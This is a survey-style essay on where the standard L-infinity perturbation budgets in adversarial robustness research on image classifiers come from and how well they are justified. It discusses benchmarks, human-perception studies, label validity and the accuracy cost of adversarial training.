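Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, chose their limit after attacking an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. The fast gradient sign method halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32/255 and fell almost to zero at 128/255, where the noise made pictures unrecognisable even to people. Attacks with many small steps fooled the network more often without destroying the image.

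They limited all their further experiments to 16/255 because people would see at most a little noise and because attacks could already cause many errors within that limit. The first reason rests on their own judgement of the pictures, not a measurement. The second makes the budget convenient for experiments, but it does not show that a classifier ought to withstand such changes. They then printed the attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs, so the changes had to survive a printer and a camera.

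The same three researchers then helped run a competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted either attacks or defences for ImageNet-style images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They told each attack program the budget and moved any pixel value that exceeded it back into the permitted range. Then they ran every defence on the resulting images.

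Their account gives no reason for the four values, although the largest matches the limit from the 2016 experiments. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes rules of the same design, in which the limit was a whole number of steps from 4 to 16, and says the limits were meant to keep the distortions visually imperceptible.

The final scores pooled all four budgets, so they do not give robust accuracy at any one of them. Later work nevertheless used the largest budget as a single bound. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tests attacks on the competition's defences at 16/255, which it calls the "competition distortion bound". For attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, it doubles the budget to 32/255.

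### The Mądry challenges

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made adversarial training with PGD the standard defence. They used a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They say that the set of permitted changes should capture how similar two images look, and they cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the L-infinity ball as a natural choice. They do not explain why the radius should be 0.3 on one dataset and 8/255 on the other.

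These budgets spread along with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, who published their code and invited other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. For the challenge, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, released one and kept the other secret. An attack result was comparable with earlier ones only if it used the same budget. Croce and colleagues report that it became common to test new attacks on these networks and those of one other group.

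Later papers could then keep using the same value without making any new argument about images. For example, *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST specifically to compare its robust accuracy with that of other published models.

### Why MNIST tolerates 0.3

A budget of 0.3 is 76.5 steps on the 8-bit scale, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. It is feasible on MNIST because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. The perturbation can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 restores both exactly. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of strokes, can end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

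Mądry and colleagues found that their network had learned something similar. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

ReLU(αx − β)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, any pixel that starts below 0.1 still gives an output of 0 after a change of 0.3. The filter thus removes every permitted change to the dark background, which is most of an MNIST image. White pixels still pass some of the change on, since their output can range from 0.3 to 0.6.

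Thresholding does not explain all of the network's robustness. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

The trained network's accuracy also dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining it at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 failed above 0.3. The paper attributes the failure to the clearly visible distortion, but visibility to people cannot by itself stop a network from learning. At 0.4, perturbed black pixels are still darker than perturbed white ones, so the failure there more likely comes from the training method or the grey pixels. From 0.5 upwards, the ball around every image contains the same grey image, so no training method could succeed.

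Thresholding does not work on CIFAR-10, whose photographs use the whole brightness range. A change of up to 0.3 can move a mid-grey pixel from 128 to anywhere between 52 and 204. High robust accuracy at 0.3 on MNIST is therefore not evidence that a method could be robust at a similar budget on photographs.

### RobustBench and the smaller budgets

RobustBench standardized these customary budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues refer to thresholds "established in the literature" and say that researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same. That is a sensible purpose, but Mądry and colleagues do not report checking labels to choose 8/255. Reusing 8/255 for CIFAR-100 is natural because its images have the same size and format as those in CIFAR-10, although its 100 classes are harder to tell apart.

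Croce and colleagues do not explain why ImageNet has half the CIFAR budget. One possible reason, based on the linear argument, is that a 224 × 224 input has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε gives an attacker many more small changes to add up. The ImageNet budget is also a quarter of the competition's maximum, but competitors had to fool classifiers they could neither inspect nor query, which generally takes a larger budget. RobustBench gives the attack full access to the network.

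Papers on verification often report results at 2/255 alongside 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 1/255 on datasets with larger images, such as TinyImageNet. They probably use smaller budgets because larger balls are harder to verify. At 8/255, De Palma's adversarially trained network had a certified accuracy of 0.0%. At a smaller budget, more proofs succeed and differences between methods become visible, while results at 8/255 can be compared with those from attacks. Tjeng and colleagues likewise used 0.1 instead of 0.3 for their exact MNIST result. Although 1/255 was probably chosen because verifiers can handle it, it is also the value that the pixel-precision argument supports best.

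| Dataset | Budget | Origin | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1/255 (printed as 0.007) | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Smallest step in an 8-bit image |
| MNIST | 0.25 | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Pixels are nearly black or white, and people can still read the digits |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 (not in pixel units) | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | None |
| ImageNet | Up to 16/255 | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | At most a little visible noise, and attacks already succeed |
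| ImageNet-style pictures | 4, 8, 12 or 16/255 | NIPS 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues | None in the organisers' account |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None for the value |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None for the value |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | RobustBench, Croce and colleagues | Established in the literature; the true label should stay the same |
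| ImageNet | 4/255 | RobustBench, Croce and colleagues | Established in the literature; the true label should stay the same |

### The DEEPSEC dispute

In 2019, Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Its CIFAR-10 tests used budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, or about 25 and 51 steps, and some tests went as high as 0.6. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that these values were too large to be meaningful. He wrote that the main CIFAR-10 budgets were three and six times the usual one, and that the whole purpose of a limit is to ensure that the true label cannot change.

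His objection is conclusive for the largest budgets. At a budget of 0.6, a black pixel can take any value from 0 to 0.6 and a white pixel any value from 0.4 to 1. Every pixel can therefore take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, so the ball around any image contains a low-contrast copy of every other image. A classifier that met the specification would have to label the same faint picture of a truck as both a cat and a truck. Mądry and colleagues had already made a similar point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

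The case against 0.1 is less clear-cut. Carlini had said months earlier, in a public thread on DEEPSEC's code page, *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019), that people often find CIFAR-10 images with a distortion of 0.1 hard to classify. He gave no measurements and left the claim out of his finished critique.

The repository's owner replied that the literature had no uniform standard, that budgets in related papers ranged from 0 to 32 steps, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini answered that no other paper tested only 32/256 on CIFAR-10. That is 0.125, slightly more than the 0.1 DEEPSEC actually used. He listed five papers with a narrow choice of budgets: three used 8 steps, one used 4 for its iterative attacks, and one used 0.013 or 0.0085, about 3 and 2 steps. Other papers tested a range of budgets, in one case from 1 to 32 steps.

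Carlini also pointed out that the passage by Goodfellow and colleagues examined how networks respond to large steps and did not evaluate defences. Their 0.1 applied to preprocessed images, a point the thread does not mention, so it does not justify 0.1 in pixel units.

Another objection was that a ranking at a much larger budget is unfair to Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because they trained it for 8/255 and the larger budget tests it outside its stated aim. Carlini welcomed papers that test a range of budgets, including large ones, since accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows, but he held that anyone who reports a single value should pick a representative one.

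### Is 8/255 too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object to the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They call AutoAttack at this budget "unrealistically strong" because a simple program can recognise the altered images. The program uses a Fourier transform to measure how much fine and coarse detail an image contains, then passes the result to a standard classifier that labels the image clean or attacked.

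Lorenz and colleagues attacked an undefended network and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped a detector. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the best image-only version of the detector caught all of them. The same version missed 53% of the images from DeepFool and 43% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, two methods that search for the smallest change that fools the network. It missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on a 32 × 32 version of ImageNet but only about 4% on a 64 × 64 version. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to larger images. They also tested smaller budgets and did not change their conclusions.

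These results give good reason to doubt that a real attacker would use AutoAttack at 8/255 against an undefended network. Such networks usually fail below 1/255, so the attack makes changes many times larger than necessary. DeepFool stops soon after the predicted class changes and leaves fewer traces. But the specification at 8/255 also covers every smaller change, including any that the detector would miss.

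Lorenz and colleagues also tested the detector on attacks that were not designed to evade it. In their account of the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about a detector can make an image that fools both it and the classifier. The detector raises false alarms too. Its reported F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, implies about 23 false alarms for every 300 attacked images, or nearly 8% of clean images if there are as many clean images as attacked ones. Because Lorenz and colleagues tested an undefended network, their results do not show whether 8/255 is a poor budget for ranking the defended networks on RobustBench.

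By contrast, *DEEPSEC* had concluded that larger changes are not necessarily easier to detect. Carlini and RobustBench said the limit was meant to ensure that the correct label still fits, which is a separate matter from how easy the change is to detect.

### One number or several

A fixed budget makes results comparable. If one defence has 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 and another has 50% at 8/255, these figures don't show which is more robust. A shared budget also stops researchers from choosing the one at which their own method looks best, and it lets a benchmark retest every network under the same conditions. These benefits don't depend on 8/255 being the right number, and a convention of 6/255 would have provided them equally well.

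The drawback of a standard budget is that research can adapt to it. The MNIST network's accuracy drops sharply just above 0.3, which shows how closely a defence can fit its training budget. Scionis and colleagues found that networks can change rank when the budget changes, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks have overfitted to the few networks everyone tested them on. The 2017 competition avoided part of this problem by drawing the budget for each batch from four values, so a defence tuned to one value would have gained little on batches that used the others. Reporting accuracy at several budgets, including 8/255, offers the same protection and still allows comparison with earlier work.

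## At what budget do people notice a change or see another class?

Researchers often defend a budget by saying that the changes it permits are too small to matter to a person. This can mean that people cannot tell the altered image from the original, or that they see the change but still give the image the same label. In tests, people rarely noticed changes of 1/255 but often noticed changes of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, changes of 8/255 can also turn some images, probably a few in every hundred, into images of another class.

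Requiring a perturbation to be invisible is stricter than requiring that people still see the same class. People who cannot tell two images apart have no basis for labelling them differently, but they can see grain all over a photograph of a truck and still call it a truck. The specification requires a correct label, so the perturbation only has to leave the class people see unchanged. Invisibility matters in practice where someone inspects the images, because a visible change may give the attacker away.

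### Three tests of visibility

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed online participants an original ImageNet photograph and an attacked version of it, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. The attacked version was made against a network trained to resist that kind of attack. Asked whether the two images were the same, participants called 7% of pairs different at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

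Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so each figure includes some mistakes. If they made this mistake equally often when they missed a real change, they noticed about 3%, 7% and 36% of the changes.

The 330 participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* did better, but their task was easier because they first saw examples of clean and altered pictures. Each person then judged five versions of each of ten bird photographs: the clean original and versions attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They recognised most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, but almost always missed changes of 1/255.

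Forty of the 50 pictures were altered, so anyone who answered "perturbed" every time would have detected all 40. That strategy does not explain the 80% figure, because the detection rate at 1/255 was low. Attacks at 1/255 already defeat undefended networks, so an attacker does not need a visible change to fool them.

A third test comes from pose estimation, in which a network locates a person's joints in a photograph. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the attacked version on the right. People rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them and 3 if they saw one that did. The average rating rose from 1.14 at a budget of 1/255 to 1.96 at 8/255 and 2.86 at 32/255.

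Shah and colleagues convert these averages into probabilities by assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve. This gives a 1.03% chance that a person notices a change of 1/255 and a 47.9% chance at 8/255. But a bell curve is a poor fit for a scale with three values, and the averages contradict some of the results. If p₂ and p₃ are the shares of 2s and 3s, then

average rating = 1 + p₂ + 2p₃

An average of 1.14 means that between 7% and 14% of the ratings were above 1. The share is 7% if those ratings were all 3s and 14% if they were all 2s. The last column of the table gives this range for each average.

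| Budget | Same or different, shown in turn | Spotting altered birds | Difference seen side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Not tested | Almost always missed | 7–14% |
| 2/255 | 7% | Seldom spotted | 8–15% |
| 4/255 | 11% | More than half | 22–44% |
| 8/255 | 39% | Over 80% | 48–96% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | Not tested | 77–100% |
| 32/255 | Not tested | Not tested | 93–100% |

All three studies found that detection rates rose clearly between 2/255 and 8/255, but they disagree about how visible 8/255 is. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In the first test, people had to remember a photograph across a blank screen. In the second they saw each bird five times, and in the third they could compare the two images region by region. A moderator who glances at uploads has no original to compare with and is not looking for faint grain, so even the lowest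 of these rates may overestimate how often a moderator would notice the change.

The rates also describe only the images that particular attacks produced, and changes of the same L-infinity size can look very different. Raising every pixel value by 8 steps makes a photograph slightly brighter, which few people would notice without the original, while raising some pixels by 8 steps and lowering their neighbours by 8 produces grain.

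The bird study concludes that images attacked at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful adversarial examples, and that robustness at small budgets deserves more attention. This is reasonable for systems with a human operator, but less so for an automatic filter that processes millions of images nobody looks at, because the attacker doesn't need to hide the change.

### The same budget in sky and in texture

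Visibility also depends on where in the picture the change is. In *Active Image Indexing*, Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022) alter images slightly before publication so that a search engine can find copies of them more easily. In one photograph, an alteration limited to 4/255 per pixel value shows in flat regions such as sea or sky. When a model of human vision sets the limit for each pixel instead, the alteration is much harder to see, even though the largest change is 23/255.

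The second version puts the change where people are bad at seeing it. Its average squared change is also about 1.6 times as large, so it is not simply a faint alteration with a few extreme pixels.

The model accounts for people being less sensitive to changes in dark regions and for strong local contrast hiding small changes. Its formula gives a just noticeable difference of 3 steps out of 255 for flat medium grey, about 13 for an equally bright region with strong edges (a brightness gradient of 100 in the formula), and 17 for flat black. The model then allows about five times as much change in blue as in green because people see blue differences less well.

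These numbers come from a formula, and the comparison relies on one photograph and the researchers' own judgement, but it is easy to confirm the direction of the effect by adding noise to any picture with sky in it. A single ε for the whole image cannot match the threshold of visibility everywhere. An ε small enough to keep noise invisible in the sky excludes many changes that would be invisible in grass or hair, while a larger one permits visible grain in the sky. This is one reason to replace the norm with a perceptual distance.

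### When does the label still fit?

Write h(x′) for the label that a careful person would give to an image x′ with unlimited time. The specification makes sense for an image x with label y only if

h(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball around x

If people would see a different class in some part of the L-infinity ball around an image, the specification requires the wrong label there. A network proved robust on that image will therefore misclassify that part of the ball.

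Checking this condition is hard because nobody has a formula for h. A dataset gives the value of h only at its labelled images, and even these do not always determine what the class means. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use a toy example with one bright line in each image. The line is vertical in one class, where every pixel value is higher by a small amount a, and horizontal in the other, where every pixel value is lower by a. A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values labels every image correctly, but its answer flips once every value has shifted by a towards the other class.

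Someone who classifies the images by the direction of the line would say that the label still fits, since every pixel on the line stays brighter than every background pixel until ε reaches 0.5. Someone who classifies them by overall brightness would say that the class had changed. The original images don't show which cue defines the class, because the two cues always agree in them. Writing a specification that names a correct label requires choosing between the cues. Fawzi and colleagues don't have to choose, because they measure robustness as the average size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's own answer, whatever the true label.

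### Distances between classes

A budget ε is too large if two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart in L-infinity distance. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both, so the specification requires a classifier to give it two different labels, which is impossible.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L-infinity distance. Balls around training images from different classes therefore do not overlap until the budget reaches about 27/255. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the distance is about 0.09 and overlap begins at about 12/255. For MNIST, the distance is about 0.74, so no balls overlap at the usual budget of 0.3, but at least one pair does at 0.4.

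Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual budgets do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness, because some function can be right on all these images and throughout the balls around them. This rules out one explanation for the poor robust accuracy of real networks. But they assume that every point in a ball should have the label of the image at the centre.

The distances cannot show that people would agree with those labels, because they are measured only between images in the dataset. The nearest photograph of a dog may be 0.21 from a photograph of a cat, while an image that nobody ever took but that looks like a dog may be only 0.03 from it. Adding photographs to the dataset can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it the same.

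The L-infinity norm makes this problem worse, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ greatly in at least one pixel value. A large distance between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog therefore mostly reflects that the photographs are unrelated, and is little guide to how far an attacker must change the cat photograph's pixel values before people see a dog.

### Digits that change class inside the ball

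MNIST digits can change class for human readers even at L-infinity distances that look safe. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits within L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, aiming to change the number people read while a robust network kept its original answer. People who labeled the altered images saw a different digit in some cases, more often at 0.4 than at 0.3. Some of the networks that kept the original label had a proof of robustness for the L-infinity ball in question.

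With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can turn a white 3 on a black background into a fairly even grey 8 by dimming the 3's strokes from 1 to 0.6 and drawing the missing strokes at 0.4. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5 removes the new strokes and restores the old ones, so it still classifies the image as a 3. With a budget of 0.3, the old strokes stay at 0.7 or above and the new ones reach only 0.3, so the 8 is less convincing.

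The earlier explanation for networks' high robustness on MNIST was that they can learn something close to this rounding. On these images, the rounding makes them ignore a change that people regard as decisive. A benchmark that keeps the original label counts the answer "3" as correct, so these images can inflate robust accuracy. If a network instead answers "8", as people would, the benchmark counts that as an error.

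### Does robust accuracy level off near 90%?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence about labels for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset was still far below clean accuracy, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

To find out, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Image generators of varying quality produced these images. The researchers then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss of a network from its size and its training data. With synthetic images that match the real data perfectly, one of these laws is

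L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss L combines errors on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but the last stays at 0.48 however large both become.

A separate fit estimates accuracy under attack as about 1.2575 − 0.7496L, where L is the loss. At L = 0.48 this gives 89.8%, which is the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. The fit used a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack typically gives accuracies about one percentage point lower.

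Progress towards the limit is very slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving the gap to the limit takes roughly 370 times as much computation. The paper estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The largest training run in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations.

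The estimate of 90% thus comes from extending a curve by a factor of several hundred million. It also depends on which formula is used. A second law in the same paper fits the data with a constant of 0.52, which converts to 87% in the same way. With synthetic images of the quality then available, both laws imply a limit of about 84%.

The fit alone cannot show where a constant in a fitted curve comes from, because the constant includes everything that more parameters and more images of this kind cannot fix, such as weaknesses of the training method or the type of network. Bartoldson and colleagues studied one family of networks with one main training method, so another method might have a higher limit. They therefore looked at the failures directly.

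### Relabelling the images that beat the best network

The best network in the study classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, leaving 2,629 failures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. Each rater chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then also labelled the clean versions.

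On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that had fooled the network, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The researchers assumed that people would also be right on the 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly. That gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full set, close to the limit from the scaling law.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. They call 39% of these "deceptive" because most raters saw the same wrong class as the network. One, originally a horse, looks like a dog. In the other invalid images, raters neither clearly saw the labelled class nor agreed on the network's answer.

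Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks limited only by a norm are flawed, because they can produce images that no longer fit their labels, and that benchmarks should exclude such images.

### How strong is the evidence for a human limit?

The deceptive images, about 280 or 2.8% of the test set, are the strongest evidence. When the network and most of the people independently choose the same wrong class out of ten, the attack has probably put something recognisable into the picture. A blurred or unlucky image would be more likely to produce scattered guesses.

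The 90.46% figure is weaker evidence that the budget imposes a limit, because people also mislabelled some of the clean images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Their clean accuracy was therefore about 89% if the 25% means percentage points, or about 85% if it means a relative fall. This means they mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images without any attack.

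This is plausible, since these images were hard even before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had already misclassified about 630 of them. People made about 950 errors on the attacked versions, an error rate of 9.5%, and the attack accounts for perhaps 550 to 650 of these errors, or about 6 percentage points. Some of the 727 "invalid" images may also have been unclear from the start, because the validity rule depends only on the attacked version.

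Only three people rated the images, and all were on the team testing the idea. They knew the images came from successful attacks, and they saw the attacked versions before the clean ones, which may have made the clean ones easier. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the images online as a quiz. Independent raters who saw clean and attacked images in random order would give a much better estimate.

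The true number of label changes could be higher than reported for two other reasons. AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, so a search for images that mislead people could succeed on some of the 7,371 images that nobody relabelled. The study also counted an image as valid if one rater confidently gave the correct answer, even if the other three saw something else.

The close match between the two estimates of 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. One ranges from 87% to 90% depending on the formula. The other includes errors on clean images and would change if the researchers attacked a different network. Both support the idea that perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a sensible goal on CIFAR-10, but neither confirms the other's exact value.

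Removing the invalid images from the benchmark also has a drawback, because it can hide real failures. AutoAttack reports one misclassified image per ball. That image may be invalid while the same ball contains another that people still label correctly but the network misclassifies. Testing at a smaller budget would keep the original test image in the benchmark, with less risk that the perturbation changes its correct label.

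A budget of 8/255 can also make training labels inaccurate. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like a mixture of horse and dog after the 10-step attack they use for training. Adversarial training then teaches the network to classify the altered picture as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues present this as a preliminary result and do not estimate how often it happens.

### Why attacks on robust networks mislead people

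An attack on an undefended network rarely changes what people see. In a 2018 study by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, images from such attacks misled people who saw them only briefly, but generally not people who had enough time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues report that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a stronger effect in 2023, using ImageNet pictures and small Euclidean budgets. People were easier to mislead when the images came from attacks on a robust network, and extra time did not always help.

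A likely reason is that an undefended network reacts to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attacker can exploit them without visibly changing the object. Adversarial training makes the network ignore many of these patterns. An attack then has to change features that people also use, such as edges, texture and colour. The share of invalid images at a given budget therefore depends on the network as well as on ε. This share may grow as defences improve, which would make the last few points of robust accuracy harder to interpret.

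*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives good reason not to rely on robust networks in place of people to judge whether a label still fits. The study took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the networks confidently assigned different classes. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

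Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted each person's choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so the pictures were not meaningless to people. The networks stayed near chance even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

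Part of this result follows from the design, because the two networks always give opposite answers. Every human choice therefore agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. One of the four could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. The paper's simulations show that a network with human-like judgement would have scored about 86%.

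A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people noticeably more often.

These results are consistent with the networks' robustness at 4/255 because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. Training at that budget directly constrains a network's answers only near photographs. Attacks on robust networks can mislead people because people and these networks use some of the same visual cues, but they can still place the boundary between two classes differently. Researchers still have to ask people whether they see the same class after changes within a given budget.

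## What does training for a larger budget cost?

The standard way to make a network robust at a chosen budget is adversarial training, which trains it on attacked images. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and larger budgets tend to lower it more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that CIFAR-10 networks defended at 8/255 are on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than similar undefended networks. Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove this loss.

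### How the budget enters training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image in each ball instead:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For each batch, PGD first uses the current weights to search the ball around each image for a perturbed version with a high loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these perturbed images. With 10 attack steps, each adjustment takes about 11 gradient computations instead of one.

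The budget ε sets the size of the ball that PGD searches, and researchers often scale the step size with it. It also changes the training objective, which is to minimise the maximum loss within that ball. For any fixed weights, a larger ball cannot lower this maximum, so the lowest achievable loss cannot fall as ε grows.

Training for a larger budget makes a network discard more of its weak evidence, even when that evidence is genuine, as a linear classifier illustrates. The worst image in the ball lowers the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with the margin m(x) − ε‖w‖₁. Suppose a pixel value shifts by an amount a, on average, towards the correct class. Using that pixel with weight wᵢ adds a|wᵢ| to the average margin, but the perturbation can subtract ε|wᵢ|, so the pixel helps only if a is larger than ε. As ε grows, fewer pixels meet this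 condition.

A larger budget makes it riskier to train with fewer attack steps, though it does not require more. Fast methods replace the 10 steps with one or two, and some collapse during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fast method that reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without the paper's safeguard, half the runs collapsed. *SORA* (2026) compares four fast methods at several training budgets. MultiGrad's accuracy under PGD was 36.65% when trained at 12/255, but 0.00% when trained at 16/255. N-FGSM did not collapse, but its clean accuracy fell from 87.40% at 4/255 to 61.20% at 16/255.

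### The same network at several budgets

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole-number budget from 0 to 12 steps. They attacked each network at several test budgets with 20 iterations of PGD. The table shows accuracy for five of the networks.

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 12/255 |
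|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.58% | 18.15% | 1.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 88.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 19.37% | 4.28% |
| 4/255 | 88.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 36.20% | 15.48% |
| 8/255 | 84.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 48.77% | 31.17% |
| 12/255 | 83.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 52.53% | 39.27% |

Training at one budget also gives weaker protection against larger attacks. The network trained at 4/255 classifies 36% of images correctly under attacks at 8/255.

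Training for a large budget also reduces accuracy against smaller attacks. Under attacks at 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 is 8 points less accurate than the one trained at 4/255.

At each test budget under 12/255 in the table, the best network had trained at a somewhat larger budget than the attack used. Sridhar and colleagues therefore recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training budget until the error under the expected attack starts to rise. In the table this gains between 1 and 4 points, though the gain might be smaller under AutoAttack.

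Robust training lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points at 4/255, 8 points at 8/255 and 10 points at 12/255, relative to the 93.02% that Bunzel uses as the reference for an undefended ResNet-18. Sridhar and colleagues' own undefended network suggests almost no loss, but it is a poor baseline because they trained it for 50 passes through the data instead of 200, and it reached only 85.58%.

Training at 12/255 may reduce clean accuracy even more. That network's accuracy falls 12 points under an attack at 2/255, but only 6 or 7 points for each further 2/255, so its clean accuracy looks oddly high. In *SORA*, the three fast methods that remained robust when trained at 12/255 had clean accuracies of only 69% to 74%.

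Large training budgets also reduce accuracy on images with everyday damage. Sridhar and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, simulated weather and similar defects. Accuracy was about 82% for training budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, 75% for 8/255 and 69% for 12/255.

### Where results stand

Papers on robust networks seldom say how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training. Bunzel filled this gap in July 2026 for all 186 networks in four RobustBench rankings. Three of the rankings use L-infinity budgets:

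| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost | Most robust network (clean, robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 93.6%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 75.13%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.80%, 62.12% |

The loss is relative to an undefended network of the same architecture (an exact match) or a related one. Only 41 of the 96 matches on CIFAR-10 are exact, but the loss for those 41 is 7.9 points, nearly the same as for all 96. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 14.0 points for the ten exact matches and 17.5 for all matches. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

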